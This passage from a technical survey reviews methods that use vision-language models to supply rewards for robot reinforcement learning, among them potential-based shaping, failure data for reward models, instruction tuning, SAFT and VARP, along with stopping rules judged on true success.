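*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applies this idea to AI preference labels. Its method, VLM-PBRS, trains a network on VLM comparisons of single images, much as RL-VLM-F does, and uses the network's score as the potential. It limits the potential to between 0 and 0.9, below the true reward of 1 for success, so that reaching the goal is always rewarded.

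The experiments covered four Meta-World tasks and three in Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen full of distracting objects, with five runs per method. The VLMs were small open models. A million-step run needs about 5,000 questions, at 20 questions every 4,000 steps. In a separate test, 10 questions per session worked about as well as 40, but 5 worked worse.

Policies learned faster with VLM-PBRS than with the success signal alone on all seven tasks, though only slightly on Drawer Open and Door Open. On those two, the VLM's labels were right 48% and 49% of the time, no better than always picking the same image. On Button Press, the labels were right 59% of the time, which was enough for policies to learn faster with VLM-PBRS than with the hand-written dense reward.

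Another baseline added RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the same success signal, instead of using the potential-based form. This helped about as much as VLM-PBRS on Window Open and the kitchen's microwave task, but interfered with learning on Button Press and the other two kitchen tasks.

To measure the effect of label accuracy, the researchers replaced the VLM with a scripted oracle on Door Open and flipped a fixed share of its labels at random. They ran 20 seeds at each accuracy level. Higher accuracy generally meant faster learning, and the labels clearly improved sample efficiency at 60% accuracy and above. Runs with mostly wrong labels at first did worse than runs trained on the success signal alone. But runs at every accuracy level eventually did better than that baseline on average, even when all the labels were wrong.

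The paper suggests that a wrong potential may still make exploration more efficient. The formula suggests one possible reason. Shaping lowers the correct value of each state by its potential, so the correct values are negative before any success. A new critic's estimates start near zero, which is too high. As the critic lowers its estimates for familiar states, unfamiliar states look better by comparison, and the arm moves toward them. A constant potential would have the same effect without any labels, so training with one would test this explanation.

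The baseline also had a larger replay buffer, with a million steps compared with 200,000 for VLM-PBRS, so some of the gain might come from training on fresher experience. The result is good evidence that wrong labels need not ruin a policy trained this way, but weaker evidence that they help.

VLM-PBRS needs a true success signal throughout training. A simulator can supply this automatically, but checking success on a real drawer requires a sensor or a person. When the signal is available, the VLM is needed only to speed up learning. Users who chose AI labels because they had no way to check success can't use the method as it stands.

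Tan and colleagues avoid this drawback by using their reward model to determine when the task is done. The program counts an attempt as successful once estimated progress reaches 95%. The guarantee then applies only to estimated success. If the model estimates 96% progress for a drawer that is almost fully open, the best policy under this reward is to stop there.

Even with a perfect success signal, the guarantee covers only which policy is best, and the robot may not find that policy. The guarantee holds when the potential changes during training, so the VLM can keep labelling. However, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* lists frequent changes to the potential as a possible obstacle to learning.

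### Failed attempts as training data

Shaping limits the damage from bad scores but doesn't correct them. If a reward model can't tell failures from successes, it probably needs more failed runs in its training data. A reward model trained during the run, as in RL-VLM-F, gets plenty of these because a robot fails constantly while learning. The shortage mainly affects general reward models. Adding failed runs improved Robometer's rankings in its developers' own tests.

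Tian and colleagues compared three general reward models with human judgments of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs the same way people did for picking and placing, but only 52 to 62% for tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

They then added examples of failure to the prompt for one of these methods, with GPT-5 as the VLM. Written descriptions of common failures made no significant difference. Adding videos of the failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pushing and pulling. Accuracy on the hardest tasks, pouring and tool use, rose by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a reward for every moment of the failed attempt.

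Nobody had labelled those moments by hand. As in CLIFT, the VLM proposed several reward sequences, and a program kept one that agreed with a person's choice between two attempts. The failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test, so the gains may be smaller on a new task. The experiment also did not train any policies.

Tian and colleagues respond to three objections to collecting more failures. The first is that VLMs have already seen countless accidents online, but they reply that such data rarely show which robot behaviour a person would penalise. The second is that cameras miss forces and touch, but people judged the same videos accurately without that information. The third is that a reward model could report its uncertainty instead. They answer that without failed examples, it is very hard to calibrate how often a model mistakes failure for success.

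Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, tested which failures are worth collecting, and they did train policies. They fine-tuned Robometer on failures from four sources, keeping the successful demonstrations the same:

- **Guided failures.** A person moves the arm through a mistake by hand, resets the scene, and the arm repeats the motion on camera.
- **Policy attempts.** The robot's starting policy, $\pi_0$, tries the task, and a person grades the result. Collecting an attempt takes about half as long as a guided failure.
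- **Human videos.** A person makes the mistakes with their own hands, without a robot.
- **Simulated failures.** A program rebuilds the real scene in a simulator, alters a successful run and grades the result automatically. After the scene is built, each extra failure costs almost nothing.

They then trained a real robot arm on three tasks: removing a lid, pouring and stacking cups. Each policy was trained once and tested 20 times per task. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the fine-tuned versions. Guided failures gave the highest average.

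Each average covers 60 trials. If two rewards were equally good, a gap of 20 points would appear only about 3% of the time, so luck in the test trials probably doesn't explain the improvement. But each policy was trained only once, so some of the improvement could be luck in training. The 13-point range among the four sources is too small to rank them.

On the cup-stacking task, training with the original Robometer reduced the policy's success rate from 45% to 5%. Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before the arm had moved any cups, because it counted cups that were already stacked at the start as progress. The robot's reward also included a person's judgment of whether each attempt had succeeded, but this did not prevent the drop, since a learned reward that does not cancel out can outweigh a true success signal.

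Fine-tuning Robometer on five to ten failure examples per task generally helped, but it ranked attempts worse than before fine-tuning when trained on 20 policy attempts per task or on 25 to 30 simulated failures. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also trained for longer when they had more data, so overtraining may be the cause. Simple, textureless simulations worked as well as realistic ones with five examples per task, but with ten, the simple ones made the reward model worse.

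They also put five graded failures in GPT-4o's prompt without fine-tuning the model, and its scores barely changed. Tian and colleagues saw larger gains with GPT-5 and, on the hardest tasks, with rewards for every moment. Either difference could explain why the results differ.

### Tuning the instruction on demonstrations

A VLM that rewards unfinished attempts, as in the nut-assembly failure, may only need a better instruction. Gumbsch and colleagues developed Demo2Reward to find better instructions automatically. A person labels the frames of a few demonstrations as finished or unfinished. A second VLM receives the current instruction and examples of the mistakes it causes, then writes a new version. The program keeps the new version if it scores higher on

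$$\text{share of unfinished clips rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of finished clips accepted}.$$

The weight is small because false successes do much more damage than missed ones. But this means that always answering "no" scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, so the search can get stuck there. To reduce that risk, the 100-round search is repeated ten times and the best instruction is kept.

With three demonstrations per task, the tuned instructions produced no false successes on those demonstrations, but the VLM still missed many real successes. For the nut, the share of finished clips it recognised rose from 0.6% to only 14.9%.

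The policies still improved. On four Meta-World tasks with ten seeds each, tuning the instruction raised success by up to 40% over the original. It also helped on two tasks in another simulator, with five seeds each. With an instruction tuned on ten demonstrations, a real arm learning to put a lid on a pot did about as well as with a hand-made success check, over three seeds. Because the tuning happens before training, it adds no VLM calls while the robot learns.

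The demonstrations include unfinished attempts but no failed ones, so perfect scores on them do not rule out false successes on near misses. Some instructions are also odd. One for closing a box requires the box to be lifted off the table, and another calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM misidentifies its color. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may stop working when the camera or lighting changes.

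Demo2Reward works only with yes-or-no judgments so far. For preference labels, a similar search could score each wording by how many known pairs the VLM orders correctly, but this is untested.

### Symmetry and smoothness

A reward model may be roughly right about a task but score it inconsistently. For example, it may give a pole leaning 15 degrees to the left a higher score than one leaning 15 degrees to the right, though the two positions are equally good. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) correct such errors without preference labels or true rewards. Their method, SAFT, adjusts a small part of a CLIP-style model during policy training, using one of two losses.

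The first is for tasks with a symmetry:

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spread}(\text{equivalent images}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spread}(\text{different images}).$$

Here "spread" is the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model gives the two leaning poles 0.6 and 0.4, the first term pulls those rewards together. The second term keeps the model from giving every image the same reward. The other loss, for tasks where nearby states should have similar rewards, penalises reward changes that are out of proportion to the change in state.

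Koussios and colleagues tested SAFT on four tasks, with five seeds each: two simple control tasks, a reaching arm, and a robot hand turning a cube. Policies learned faster on all four. The rewards also moved closer to the true reward as measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping because neither changes the best policy. The distance fell from 0.43 to 0.28 for the pole on a cart, but only from 0.34 to 0.31 for the reaching arm.

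For these main tests, the researchers first trained the model on the true reward until it could partly solve each task, so the results don't show how SAFT would work on a typical off-the-shelf model. In a separate test without this preparation, the original model failed to learn the pole task, but SAFT made the task learnable. SAFT doesn't help if the model can't interpret the scene at all.

Koussios and colleagues estimate that SAFT saved between 670 and 13,516 comparisons per task. Their baseline paired consecutive images, which differ very little, so the saving might have been smaller with better-chosen pairs. SAFT also roughly doubled training time, from 29 to 63 hours for the cube, and a person had to choose the symmetry or smoothness rule for each task.

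SAFT also helped a model first trained on comparisons, though the gains were smaller. The same losses could in principle supplement the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Regularising the reward by the policy's behaviour

Singh and colleagues designed VARP to address reward models that fall behind as the policy changes. One part of it improves the labels by drawing the robot's path on the final image, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 68% to 84% for attempts that ended almost identically. This helps when the path matters, and it needs a camera whose position and lens settings are known.

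The other part changes the reward model's loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{comparisons}} - \lambda \times (\text{average learned return of the current policy}).$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the second term. Singh and colleagues intend this term to keep the reward model from overvaluing unsuccessful behaviour. But minimising the loss raises the reward for whatever the policy currently does, and the second term doesn't distinguish successes from failures. If an arm has learned to hold the drawer nearly open, the term raises the reward for that behaviour unless the comparisons counteract it.

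The evidence for VARP's added term is thin. VARP's success rates on Meta-World come from runs that also used the drawn paths. Singh and colleagues tested the term separately using labels from a scripted oracle, so the test doesn't show whether the term helps with a VLM's mistakes. They report 20 to 30% higher returns on simulated walking and running. For Meta-World, they report the learned reward, which the term raises by design. They don't state the number of seeds. The drawn paths are therefore the better-supported part of VARP, and fresh labels are a safer way to keep a reward model up to date.

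### When to stop training

None of these remedies ensures that the last policy is the best one. A user therefore needs a stopping rule based on true success:

1. Set aside test episodes with fixed starting positions and a ground-truth success check. Never use them to train the policy or the reward model.
2. Test the starting policy, then test again at regular intervals. Save the policy, critic, replay buffer and reward model each time.
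3. Stop when the average of the last three tests falls clearly below the best earlier average, or when it has stopped rising for a period chosen in advance.
4. Retest the best few checkpoints on new episodes and keep the one with the highest true success rate. Use a further set of episodes for any published figure.

With 50 episodes per test and a true success rate of 80%, two tests of the same policy can easily differ by 15 points. Averages of three tests should usually stay within about 9 points of each other, so a drop of 10 points is a reasonable sign that the policy has got worse. Comparing against the best earlier average makes some false alarms likely, but they do little harm because the user can resume from the saved run.

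The starting policy should be among the candidates when choosing which policy to keep. In the cup-stacking experiment, this would have meant keeping the original policy, which had a 45% success rate, instead of the trained one, which had 5%. The test should also record what happens in failed attempts, because the success rate can rise even while the robot opens the wrong drawer more often.

Neither the learned reward nor a reward model's test scores can replace this check. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found that the trained policy's success rate had a correlation of only 0.40 with how well the reward ranked recorded attempts, and 0.24 with how well it recognised success in recordings. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The badly broken reward for stacking cups could be identified from its test scores, so the scores are useful for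 rejecting a reward model before training.

Measuring true success on a real robot is slow. With 50-second episodes like those in SPEAR's hardware experiment, 50 attempts take about 42 minutes, plus the time to reset the scene. Testing less often is better than running very small tests, because ten attempts are too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from an 80% one.
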